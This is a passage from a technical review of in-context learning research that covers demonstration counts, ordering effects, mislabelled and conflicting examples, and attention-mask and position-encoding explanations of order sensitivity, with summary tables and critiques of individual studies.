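Even when a prompt lists the possible labels, a model may give one of them too often, and demonstrations can help correct this. In *Delta-KNN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B decide from people's descriptions of a picture whether they had Alzheimer's disease. Without demonstrations, the model recognised every patient in one test set but only 15% of the healthy participants. With four random demonstrations, two per label, it recognised 93% of the patients and 58% of the healthy participants, and accuracy rose from 57.6% to 75.7%. The prompt already described the task and the linguistic signs to look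 for, so the demonstrations helped mainly by correcting the model's bias towards diagnosing Alzheimer's. An instruction stating that half the participants were healthy might also have reduced this bias.

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) directly compared written rules with examples. They had OpenAI's GPT 5.4 classify messages from economics experiments. The prompt contained either a one-line instruction or the full codebook written for human annotators, with or without the codebook's worked examples. One task was to identify promises. The other two were to rate strategic thinking on a game theory scale that counts a player's steps of reasoning about what others will do. The table gives accuracy in percent.

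| Task | Number of examples | One line | One line and examples | Codebook | Codebook and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 21 | 73.2 | 89.8 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| Strategy, voting game | 13 | 47.4 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Strategy, coordination games | 5 | 49.6 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 81.7 |

In the voting game, the codebook and the examples were nearly interchangeable, and using both added little. In the coordination games, five examples could not replace the codebook. In the promise task, the codebook barely helped, while the examples added 14 points even with the codebook. GPT 5.4 presumably knows what a promise is, so the examples may have shown what these annotators counted as one, which the written definitions had not conveyed. The promise task also had the most examples, which could explain the gain instead, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Extra reasoning did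 not make up for a missing rule, and in the voting game with the one-line instruction it lowered accuracy by 11.5 points.

### How many demonstrations help

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small models on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used up to 15 demonstrations, drawn from ten random sets. They listed the labels in the prompts and scored each model by comparing only the probabilities of those labels, so the gains cannot come from the answer format. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, without demonstrations and with the best number of demonstrations, shown in brackets.

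| Model | QNLI (questions and answers) | MNLI (general text) | SciTail (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.4 → 73.1 (8) | 39.5 → 45.4 (1) | 32.2 → 56.6 (15) |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 66.6 → 81.9 (10) | 50.8 → 80.6 (15) | 41.2 → 74.5 (5) |
| Mistral 7B | 84.0 → 84.1 (3) | 68.7 → 71.8 (10) | 72.5 → 72.8 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 → 82.2 (1) | 63.4 → 68.6 (1) | 78.2 → 86.5 (1) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7 → 89.6 (15) | 79.9 → 80.9 (15) | 83.8 → 86.2 (10) |

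Models that did badly without demonstrations gained the most from them. The smallest gains may not be real, because each best score is the highest of eight few-shot settings on the same test questions. Dikaios and colleagues conclude that a few examples generally suffice, but 10 or 15 worked best in seven of the fifteen cases, though Llama 3.1 did best with one example on every dataset.

Researchers who test only a few demonstrations can also wrongly conclude that demonstrations harm a model. With up to five demonstrations, Phi-4 Mini's answers on MNLI shifted heavily towards a single label, but with 15 it scored 30 points above zero-shot.

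One demonstration is especially risky because it shows only one label. Dikaios and colleagues measured the resulting bias with the total variation distance,

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_y - t_y|$$

where $p_y$ is the share of the model's answers that have label $y$ and $t_y$ is the true share. MNLI has three equally common labels, so a model that always gave the same answer would have a distance of ½(2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 0.67. Llama 3.2's distance was 0.26 without demonstrations and 0.28 after one example of entailment, where the second sentence follows from the first. After one example labelled "neutral" it was 0.61, close to a complete collapse.

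The dementia study found the same problem. With most selection methods, a single demonstration gave much lower accuracy than none, which Li and colleagues attribute to the prompt showing only one label. Accuracy peaked at four demonstrations and then fluctuated as the number rose to 12. On the harder of the two datasets, accuracy did not exceed zero-shot until there were four demonstrations.

Their own selection method avoided the drop, by making the zero-shot comparison for each candidate example. If $i$ is a possible demonstration and $j$ is another labelled document, its score is

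$$\delta(i,j) = P(\text{correct label of } j \mid i \text{ in the prompt}) - P(\text{correct label of } j \mid \text{no demonstration})$$

For each query, the method finds the 13 most similar labelled documents and picks the demonstrations with the highest average $\delta$ on them. With four demonstrations picked this way, Llama reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 75.7% with random ones. Random demonstrations did not reliably help other models. They lowered Mistral 7B from 63% to 55% on the harder dataset, although that is a difference of only about ten of the 130 participants.

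### Order in very long prompts

Many models now accept hundreds of demonstrations, but adding more does not always reduce order sensitivity. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found that sensitivity stayed low when models sorted bank customers' questions into 77 types. But on reasoning tasks, where each demonstration includes a worked solution, results varied more across five random orders as the number of demonstrations rose towards 128. This happened both in Qwen2.5 14B and in Qwen3 14B, which reasons at length before it answers.

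The paper's explanation is that a model learns from the demonstrations in sequence, much as a student works through a textbook, and that abrupt changes of subject disrupt the learning. To measure abruptness, a separate model turns each demonstration into a vector $e_i$, and the angle between successive steps shows how sharply the sequence turns:

$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{(e_i - e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\lVert e_i - e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}$$

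Orders with larger average angles had lower accuracy on three kinds of mathematics, with a correlation of −0.55. According to the paper, the spread grows with more demonstrations because a random order is then more likely to contain sharp turns.

That explanation of the growth is doubtful. The correlation uses the average angle, which varies less between random orders when it is taken over 126 angles than over 14. If the average angle determined accuracy, random orders should differ less in accuracy as demonstrations are added.

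A controlled experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. It compared smooth and jagged orders of the same demonstrations, keeping similar problems near each other in both. The table shows the accuracy gain from the smooth order, in points.

| Task and model | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Number theory, Qwen3 14B | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
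| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Geometry, Qwen3 14B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| **Average** | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The smooth order did better in all sixteen comparisons, which is good evidence that smoothness matters. But its average advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, so smoothness does not explain why the spread across random orders would increase.

A simpler explanation is that longer prompts give the model more chances to make a mistake. One geometry demonstration can be about 30 times as long as one bank customer's question, so 128 of them make a far longer prompt. The model's answer is longer too, and a small disturbance at any step can change the result. If length were the only cause, the spread across orders should grow in every model. In a repetition with new demonstrations, the spread rose between 16 demonstrations and the largest number from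 0.8 to 1.6 points in Qwen2.5 14B, from 0.8 to 1.4 in Qwen3 8B, and from 3.6 to 6.3 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it did not rise in Qwen3 14B. These results are uncertain because a standard deviation from five orders is very imprecise. One has to be about three times another before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these increases is that large.

One difference in the repetition does pass that test, and it is evidence against length alone as the cause of the spread. With 90 worked solutions from the dataset, Llama's spread was 6.3 points. With 90 solutions that Llama had generated, all with wrong final answers, the spread was 1.2 points and accuracy was slightly higher. The two sets may also have differed in length, but the result suggests that long prompts are unstable mainly when their contents are hard for the model to follow. This fits the paper's other principle, that demonstrations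 should be easy for the model to understand, better than the idea of a smooth curriculum.

It is also unclear how much the models learn from the worked solutions. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on geometry from 57.6% to 67.0%. When the researchers replaced every solution with a copy of the first one, leaving the questions and answers intact, accuracy still rose to 65.8%. The matching solutions therefore account for only about an eighth of the gain, compared with about half in Qwen3 14B.

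### Whether capable models still benefit

Models trained to reason at length may solve problems better in their own way than by following someone else's solution. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models the problems most similar to each query, along with high-quality solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, one demonstration lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8.

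Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes mistook a demonstration for the query because the two problems were similar, and copied its steps. In one case, both problems involved the digits 1 to 8, and the model used the demonstration's method for splitting digits into two groups to answer a question about divisibility by 22. In other cases, the model failed to identify which part of the demonstrated solution applied to the query. The researchers then had models compare the two problems, write down what they could reuse, and solve the query without seeing the demonstration. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME rose from 34% to 48%, although the extra steps also gave it more computation than a direct answer.

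By contrast, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports that adding worked solutions raised accuracy for Qwen3, a model family that Wang and colleagues also tested. The choice of problems may explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues used the problems most similar to the test question, and *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found that on reasoning tasks these did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones. The baselines also differ, because *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports a rise between 16 and 128 demonstrations, which does not show that 128 are better than none.

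The style of the solutions matters too. In tests by Pushkin and colleagues, Mathstral 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 83.8% of the GSM8K problems without demonstrations and at most 74.2% with human-written solutions. With solutions it had written itself, it solved 83.6%, about the same as without demonstrations. Qwen2.5 7B dropped only from 88.6% to 87.6% with the best human-written prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no special training in reasoning, improved from 67.3% to 80.3% with demonstrations, but it reached 81.4% without any when the prompt included the phrase "Let's think step by step".

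Results for other recent models are mixed. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), which tests understanding of physical fields, two demonstrations improved Gemini 3 Flash on six tasks and harmed it on eight, and its mean score fell from 24.7 to 23.0. *FewMMBench* (2026) found little or no gain for instruction-tuned models that handle images and text, and eight demonstrations were no better than four. In text classification, *TextReasoningBench* (2026) reports that four demonstrations typically gave gains of 1 to 3% for GPT-5.2 and often more than 10% for the much smaller Qwen3 8B.

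Demonstrations still help strong models considerably when they supply something the model needs and the rest of the prompt lacks, as with GPT 5.4's 14-point gain on promises. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations on a task that requires tracking positions in a graph. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) measured how well models rank patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.552 without demonstrations, 0.563 with an instruction to reason step by step, and 0.648 with worked examples.

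Larger models can gain more from demonstrations than smaller ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, took demonstrations from a different kind of problem than the query. Using formal proofs as demonstrations for logic puzzles raised accuracy over zero-shot by 0.3 points in Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, 5.3 with 12 billion and 12.3 with 27 billion. With proofs chosen by keyword search, the smallest model lost 19.3 points, while the largest still gained 9.3. On GSM8K, where the largest model already scored about 93% without demonstrations, demonstrations from other domains never added more than half a point.

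## Wrong, conflicting and mixed demonstrations

Demonstrations can mislead a model in at least three ways. A demonstration may have the wrong label, such as "negative" on a glowing film review. It may follow a different rule from the rest, such as subtracting where the others add. Or it may be correct but written differently from the query. Experiments often don't separate these cases, although the resulting drop in performance ranges from almost nothing to a complete collapse.

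Depending on the task, a wrong label may also be a correct example of a different rule. For instance, "7 ? 2 = 5" is wrong if the question mark stands for addition but correct if it stands for subtraction. This kind of mistake gives the model a coherent alternative rule to follow, while a randomly chosen label does not.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that wrong labels often lower scores only slightly. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on prompts with 16 demonstrations and replaced each label with a random one from the task's label set. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain over zero-shot in multiple choice, though it lost nearly 10 points in classification.

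Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the demonstrations' texts with unrelated sentences lowered most scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. The demonstrations apparently helped more by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible than by showing which answer belonged to which text.

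Later summaries tend to omit two limits of this finding. Some of the smaller models scored barely above guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could lower their scores only slightly. And in a task with two labels, a random label is right half the time.

### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explained the result by separating two abilities. In task recognition, a model infers from the texts and labels which familiar task it faces, then answers from what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the pairs themselves. Pure recognition makes no use of the pairing, so the probability of an answer $y$ to a query $x$ depends only on which texts $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ appear:

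$$P(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = P(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Here is a prompt for which recognition is not enough:

```
a delightful film → 1
a tedious film → 0
a moving film → 1
a dull film → 0
a charming film →
```

The answer is 1 only because of how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. Swapping the labels would change the answer to 0, and if they were assigned at random, even a perfect learner could only guess. If the labels were "positive" and "negative" instead of 1 and 0, a model could ignore the pairing and still get the answer right.

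Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly the same as models grew and demonstrations increased. With abstract labels such as 0 and 1, which were reassigned for every prompt, small models did worse than with random ordinary labels, but the largest models did much better. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones. Random labels therefore reduced accuracy more in larger models, so the 2022 result is a poor guide to them. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle abstract labels by translating them back into "positive" and "negative", which would be a more elaborate form of recognition.

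Task recognition and task learning also seem to involve different attention heads. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) scored each head for recognition by how strongly its output points towards the task's label words as a group, and for learning by how much its output favours the correct label over the others. In Llama 3 8B, the top-scoring heads on the two measures overlapped little. The strongest tenth of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. On this evidence, induction heads, which are known for copying, mainly promote whatever labels the prompt contains.

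### Flipped labels

Flipping every label creates a consistent mapping that contradicts what the label words mean. Studies of random labels score the model against the original labels, but studies of flipped labels may score it against the flipped ones, so their accuracies are not comparable.

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters and counted the ordinary answer as correct. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, on five of the eight datasets.

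| Dataset | No demonstrations | 8 correct | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film sentiment) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| IMDB (film sentiment) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

On QQP, eight demonstrations, all wrongly labeled, raised accuracy by 31 points, which is a very clear case of task recognition. On film sentiment, the model followed the flipped labels about half the time. That may be reasonable, since the prompt still asked for ordinary sentiment while every demonstration showed the reverse.

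Krishna Kumar's accuracies support the claim that eight flipped demonstrations were too few to establish the new mapping. Krishna Kumar draws the stronger conclusion that models of this size cannot override the meaning of a label, citing an override rate of exactly zero. That rate is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. More demonstrations may suffice. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned flipped sentiment labels for financial texts, though it needed substantially more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models could learn flipped labels in context.

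### When every demonstration has the same label

Random labels still show the model the range of possible answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, removed that range by giving every demonstration the same label. In the main task, six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters labelled short descriptions, such as an animal that barks and fetches sticks, as "dog" or "cat". With eight demonstrations and balanced labels, the models labelled 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions correctly. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", they labelled only 0% to 12% correctly.

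These figures count only dogs. A model that always answers "cat" scores 0% on dogs and 100% on cats, so the result amounts to a constant answer, which is no worse than guessing over the whole task. This behaviour resembles the bias towards frequent labels that *Calibrate Before Use* described in GPT-3. Applying that paper's correction to Pythia 1B raised accuracy from 0% to 60%. The same model scored only 56% with balanced labels in the main comparison, so the correction may have removed nearly all of the loss, although Liu describes the remaining 40 points as fixation that survives calibration.

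Order also affects accuracy here. When one of the eight demonstrations had the label "dog", accuracy rose from 0% to 100% if that demonstration came last, but stayed at 0% if it came first.

A version with four animals is more informative. The table shows the probability three models assigned to "dog" when it was the right answer.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B |
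|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Dog, cat, bird and fish, balanced | 0.327 | 0.563 | 0.820 |
| Dog, cat, bird and fish, at random | 0.225 | 0.461 | 0.312 |
| Cat, bird and fish only | 0.035 | 0.345 | 0.409 |
| Cat only | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Random labels reduced accuracy in this task from 78–92% with balanced labels to 45–73%, perhaps because a label chosen at random from four is usually wrong.

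In the fourth row of the table, Llama and Qwen gave "dog" a probability of 0.35 to 0.41 although no demonstration contained it, compared with almost zero without demonstrations. This is hard to reconcile with Liu's argument that models treat the labels they see as a complete list of permitted answers. The labels "cat", "bird" and "fish" seem to have indicated to these two models that the answer should be an animal, whereas a single repeated label did not have that effect.

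Liu's main evidence for the complete-list account comes from nonsense labels. When the demonstrations were labelled with a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models assigned 42% to 67% of their probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to "dog". But "dog" also received no more than 0.2% without any demonstrations, at least in the four-animal version, so the nonsense labels may have failed to raise its probability rather than lowered it. Answering with one of the five words is also a sensible way to continue such a prompt.

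To find where the repeated label takes effect, Liu used activation patching on Pythia 1B. He took the attention outputs at the final token in three of the 16 layers from a prompt with balanced labels and inserted them into the run with only "cat" labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the balanced prompt. Patching some set of layers had to work, since only attention can bring information from the demonstrations to the final token, but the effect was fairly concentrated. Across all 560 possible sets of three layers, patching closed an average of 18% of the gap. But zeroing the heads that most favoured "cat" did not help and also lowered accuracy with balanced labels, so no small group of heads is solely responsible.

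A second method, the logit lens, applies the model's output step to hidden states in earlier layers to see which word they already favour. In Llama 3.2 1B, layers 9 to 11 favoured "dog" over "cat" almost every time, even when all the labels were "cat". By layer 14, the share of cases favouring "dog" had fallen to zero. Liu concludes that the model works out the right answer and then overrides it, which would mean it encodes information that it does not use. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The share also fell with balanced labels, to 49%. And "dog" was always the right answer, so a general preference for that word in the middle layers would produce the same near-perfect score.

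### One demonstration with a different rule

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose tasks that a model can solve only by learning from the demonstrations. In one of them, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which:

```
4 ? 5 = 9
8 ? 1 = 9
7 ? 2 = 5
6 ? 7 = 13
6 ? 3 =
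```

In the operator task, three demonstrations add and one subtracts, so the best-supported answer is the sum, 9. In the other task, invented words stand for colours and objects, and one demonstration gives the wrong colour. Without demonstrations, four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models scored 32% to 42% on the operator task, where guessing would score about a third, and 3% to 8% on the invented-word task. Four correct demonstrations raised these scores to between 82% and 99%.

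Corrupting a single demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell with seven correct demonstrations and one corrupted one, and the size of the drop depended on the corrupted demonstration's position. Of the answers that changed from right to wrong in the operator task, 81% in Qwen3 4B and 71% in Llama 3.2 3B followed the corrupted operator. Choosing between the two wrong operators at random would have produced about 50%, so the models were mostly applying the corrupted demonstration's rule rather than choosing a wrong operator at random.

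Jiao and colleagues then looked for the conflict inside the models, using a modified prompt that asked for the operator instead of the result. Linear probes could read both operators from the hidden states, most clearly in the early and middle layers. That alone is not a fault, because the researchers had trained the probes to detect whether any demonstration used a given operator, and a model would need that information even to dismiss the corrupted demonstration. The logit lens showed neither operator as a likely answer until the late layers. In the last layer of one published example, the corrupted demonstration lowered the probability of the correct operator from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong one from 0 to 0.22.

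The researchers identified two groups of attention heads behind the errors. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to particular demonstrations, and their output changes sharply when one of those demonstrations is corrupted. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, lose the most support for the correct operator when the prompt contains a corrupted demonstration. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on corrupted operator prompts, in percent, when the researchers disabled five, eight or ten heads.

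| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +1.6 to +8.5 | +8.2 to +10.3 | −0.9 to −4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.9 to +1.9 | +1.6 to +1.9 | −0.4 to −4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 to +11.1 | +0.9 to +4.3 | −0.7 to −4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.0 to +4.6 | +1.3 to +2.0 | −0.9 to −4.9 |

The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the chosen heads contribute to the errors, but they account for only a small part of them. The paper highlights improvements of over 10%, which occurred in two of the 24 settings, while the average was about 4%. For a model at 75% accuracy, a 4% improvement is 3 points, compared with an average loss of 16 points.

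Some of the late heads may be involved in more than one task. In Qwen3 4B, ten of the top twenty susceptible heads were the same for the operator and invented-word tasks, compared with four of the top twenty vulnerability heads. Disabling susceptible heads found using the invented words improved accuracy on the corrupted operator prompts by 3.8% on average.

### One rule under changing symbols

In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave two Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion weights, up to 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition. They changed the operator symbol but kept the rule the same. Some prompts used "+" throughout, some used "×" throughout, and others mixed "×", "/" and "−". The paper calls the "×" prompts "multiplication-only", which is misleading because the results shown are still sums. The same researchers' follow-up, *Out of Support, Not Out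 of Reach* (2026), more aptly calls this a consistent mismatch.

With "+", the models' confidence in the right answer was high from the start. With "×", it started low but recovered as demonstrations accumulated. With mixed symbols, it stayed low and unstable even after many demonstrations. The larger model's scores fluctuated less.

Tong and colleagues explain the difference by treating the model as if it weighed up possible tasks. In simplified form, the odds of addition against a rival such as multiplication are

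$$\log\frac{P(\text{addition} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{rival} \mid \text{prompt})} = c + \sum_{n=1}^{N} e_n - s$$

where $e_n$ is the evidence for addition from the $n$-th result, $s$ is the pull of the symbol towards the rival, and $c$ covers everything else. Repeating "×" adds no new information, so $s$ counts once. If $c$ is 0, each $e_n$ is 1 and $s$ is 5, addition takes the lead at the sixth demonstration. When each demonstration has its own symbol, the pull is a sum that grows with $N$, and more demonstrations need not help.

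This fits the pattern but not the arithmetic. The product of two three-digit numbers never equals their sum, so a single demonstration should rule out multiplication. The symbols evidently affect the models' predictions even in mixed-symbol prompts, where the results leave no doubt about the rule.

The scores behind these results are log-probabilities of the four digits of one fixed answer, 1345. They can capture gradual changes in confidence that accuracy would miss, but they do not measure how often the models would add correctly. The right digit can have a fairly low probability and still be the most likely one, or a fairly high probability and still be less likely than another digit. Even if each digit has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the whole number has a probability of only 0.66. With a single target answer, it is unclear how far the pattern extends to other sums.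 The scores also do not show what the models would have answered instead, such as a product or a difference.

The experiment also does not test prompts whose demonstrations follow different rules. A prompt that mixed "3 + 4 = 7" with "3 × 4 = 12" would contain two operations but no contradiction, because the symbol in the query would show which one to apply.

### Correct demonstrations with unusual inputs

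A demonstration can lower accuracy even when its label and symbols are correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* edited between a quarter and all of 32 sentiment classification demonstrations, for instance by changing "can say" to "can't say" in a favourable review and updating its label to "negative". Accuracy fell across model families, in some cases below zero-shot accuracy. The instruction accompanied every demonstration, so failure to identify the task is unlikely to explain the drop.

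Those edits change the meaning and the label as well as the wording. The paper's tests with mathematical word problems are a cleaner case, because the researchers only added irrelevant quantities, such as the weight of some marbles, and left the question, solution and answer unchanged. These demonstrations could also reduce accuracy. Across the tasks, accuracy fell most with smaller models, harder tasks and larger shares of edited demonstrations. The paper's explanation is that demonstrations also suggest what the query will be like, so a run of negated sentences can lead the model to expect a reversal where there is none. The losses that Min and colleagues saw with unrelated texts are consistent with this explanation.

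How much harm a flawed demonstration does therefore depends on what the model has to get from the prompt. Many wrong labels can do little harm if the model can already do the task and can identify it from the texts and the range of labels, although random labels do more harm in larger models and in the task with four animals. A model can also adapt to a misleading symbol if enough demonstrations all use the same one. Flawed demonstrations do the most harm when they are the model's only source for the rule, since one contradictory example among eight can then change the answer.

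## Why reordering the same demonstrations changes the computation

Reordering demonstrations changes none of their words, but it changes which of them can influence which. Because of the causal mask, if demonstration X comes before Y, the hidden states of Y can contain information about X, while those of X are exactly what they would be without Y. Writing $f$ for the model's computation, the query receives its information from these vectors:

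$$\text{X first: } f(X),\ f(X, Y) \qquad\qquad \text{Y first: } f(Y),\ f(Y, X)$$

No vector appears in both lists, so swapping the two demonstrations changes everything the query receives from them.

### Two demonstrations, worked through

In a small invented example, the demonstrations X and Y and the query are one token each. Each token's hidden state is a pair of numbers, the first representing information about X and the second information about Y. X starts as (1, 0), Y as (0, 1) and the query as (0, 0). Each layer has one attention head, which averages the hidden states of the current token and all earlier tokens with equal weights, then adds the average to the current token's hidden state. The model has no positional encoding.

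| Hidden state | X first | Y first |
|---|---|---|
| X after layer 1 | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Y after layer 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| Query after layer 1 | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33) |
| Query after layer 2 | (1.28, 0.94) | (0.94, 1.28) |

After one layer, the query's hidden state is the same in both orders because it is an average of the original vectors. The orders differ in the second layer, where the query receives vectors that the first layer has changed. With X first, information about X reaches the query both directly and through Y, so X gets more weight. Without the mask, the query would end up with (1, 1) in either order.

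Because of the mask, reordering the demonstrations always changes the computation, but the answer may stay the same because the hidden states from two different orders may lead to the same label. In *Order Matters*, Li and colleagues found that the typical spread between orders was only about two points.

### Attention that favours certain positions

Order can also matter because most transformers have a position encoding, which makes attention scores depend on where tokens are. One simple version, ALiBi, subtracts $m(i-j)$ from the score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, where $m$ is a fixed number. Suppose demonstration tokens X and Y would otherwise have equal scores, $m$ is 1, and Y is one token nearer to the query. Y then gets $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times the weight of X, and swapping them reverses the advantage. This would happen even if their hidden states stayed the same. Llama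 and Qwen models use rotary encoding, which also tends to give nearby tokens more weight.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that removing the effect of order requires changing both the attention mask and the position encoding. Their method lets documents in a prompt attend to each other in both directions and assigns positions by relevance instead of order, so the output provably stays the same when the documents are reordered. They tested it on documents and candidate answers, not on demonstrations.

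In one test, Llama 3 8B judged which of two answers to a reasoning problem was better. It was right 80.3% of the time when the better answer came first and 66.0% when it came second. With the new method it scored 73.4% in either order, which is about the average of those two scores. The paper reports a gain of 8.1 points, but it measures this against a shuffled test on which the model scored 65.3%, oddly lower than in either fixed order. Llama 3 70B improved on its average across the two orders, from 84% to 87.6%.

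The two causes are not fully separate, because the mask itself favours early positions, as *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows. The invented example has the same bias: whichever demonstration came first counted for more. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe how this builds up over layers. They treat layer $t$ as a mixture of what a token keeps and what it receives,

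$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t$$

where $A_t$ holds the attention weights (adjusted, in models with rotary encoding, for what the head actually passes on), $I$ leaves every token unchanged, and $\lambda_t$ is the share that comes from attention. Multiplying these matrices together gives each input token's estimated influence on the final position. Under a mild condition on $A_t$, every further layer shifts influence towards the start of the prompt. Keeping more of each token's own state shifts it back towards the end, as does an encoding that favours nearby tokens. The combined result is often U-shaped, with the least influence in the middle. In 30 combinations of model and dataset, these estimates came much closer to measured influence than those of an earlier theory that considered attention alone.

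Position still matters in models without a causal mask. Diffusion language models fill in a whole answer over many steps, and every token can attend to every other. In *Where to Place the Query?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models with four demonstrations in a fixed order, moving the query to each of the five possible positions. Across query positions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on Countdown, a number puzzle. Across different sets of demonstrations, it was 1.4 on both. The query attended most strongly to the demonstrations next to it. That may not fully explain the effect of position, because moving the query also changed the order in which the models filled in their answers. They worked from left to right when the query came last, and inwards from both ends when it came first.

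### The same demonstration at different positions

In an early study of the mask's role, *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) compared models that read their input in both directions with models that read it from left to right. They took ten demonstrations, moved the first demonstration towards the end one step at a time, and recorded the hidden state of one of its tokens at each position. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the similarity between positions. Similarity was typically above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL, which reads in both directions, but fell as low as 0.553 in Llama 2 7B, which reads from left to right. The first position differed most from the others, as expected, because it is the only one where a demonstration receives no information from the rest.

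The contrast between these two older models cannot be attributed to the mask alone. Flan-T5-XL has 3 billion weights, a separate encoder and decoder, and different training and position encoding from Llama. The measurements also come from layers with different roles, since Llama's last layer prepares the prediction of the next token, while Flan-T5's last encoder layer prepares input for the decoder. A similarity of 0.90 is also hard to interpret unless we know how similar two unrelated tokens are in the same model.

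Xiang and colleagues tested each question with 20 orders of the same demonstrations, then looked at the questions a model answered correctly in most orders. On five-level film sentiment, Llama 2 13B got 58.4% of these questions wrong in at least one order, compared with 6.7% for Flan-T5-XXL. However, Flan-T5-XXL was also the least accurate model, with 36% of its majority answers correct, compared with 48% for Llama. Its stability is therefore hard to interpret, because a model can be stable by overusing one label. On MMLU, where the models had similar accuracy, the gap was much smaller, with rates of 10–11% for models that process text in both directions and 18–25% for the others.

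Xiang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to make an early demonstration's hidden states resemble those it has when placed last, and to make the prompt's final hidden state vary less between orders. The share of unstable answers on film sentiment fell from 57% to 16%. The mask still prevented early demonstrations from receiving anything from later ones, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps to produce features typical of late positions. The mask makes some difference between orders unavoidable, but training evidently affects how much that difference matters.

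### How prompts cluster

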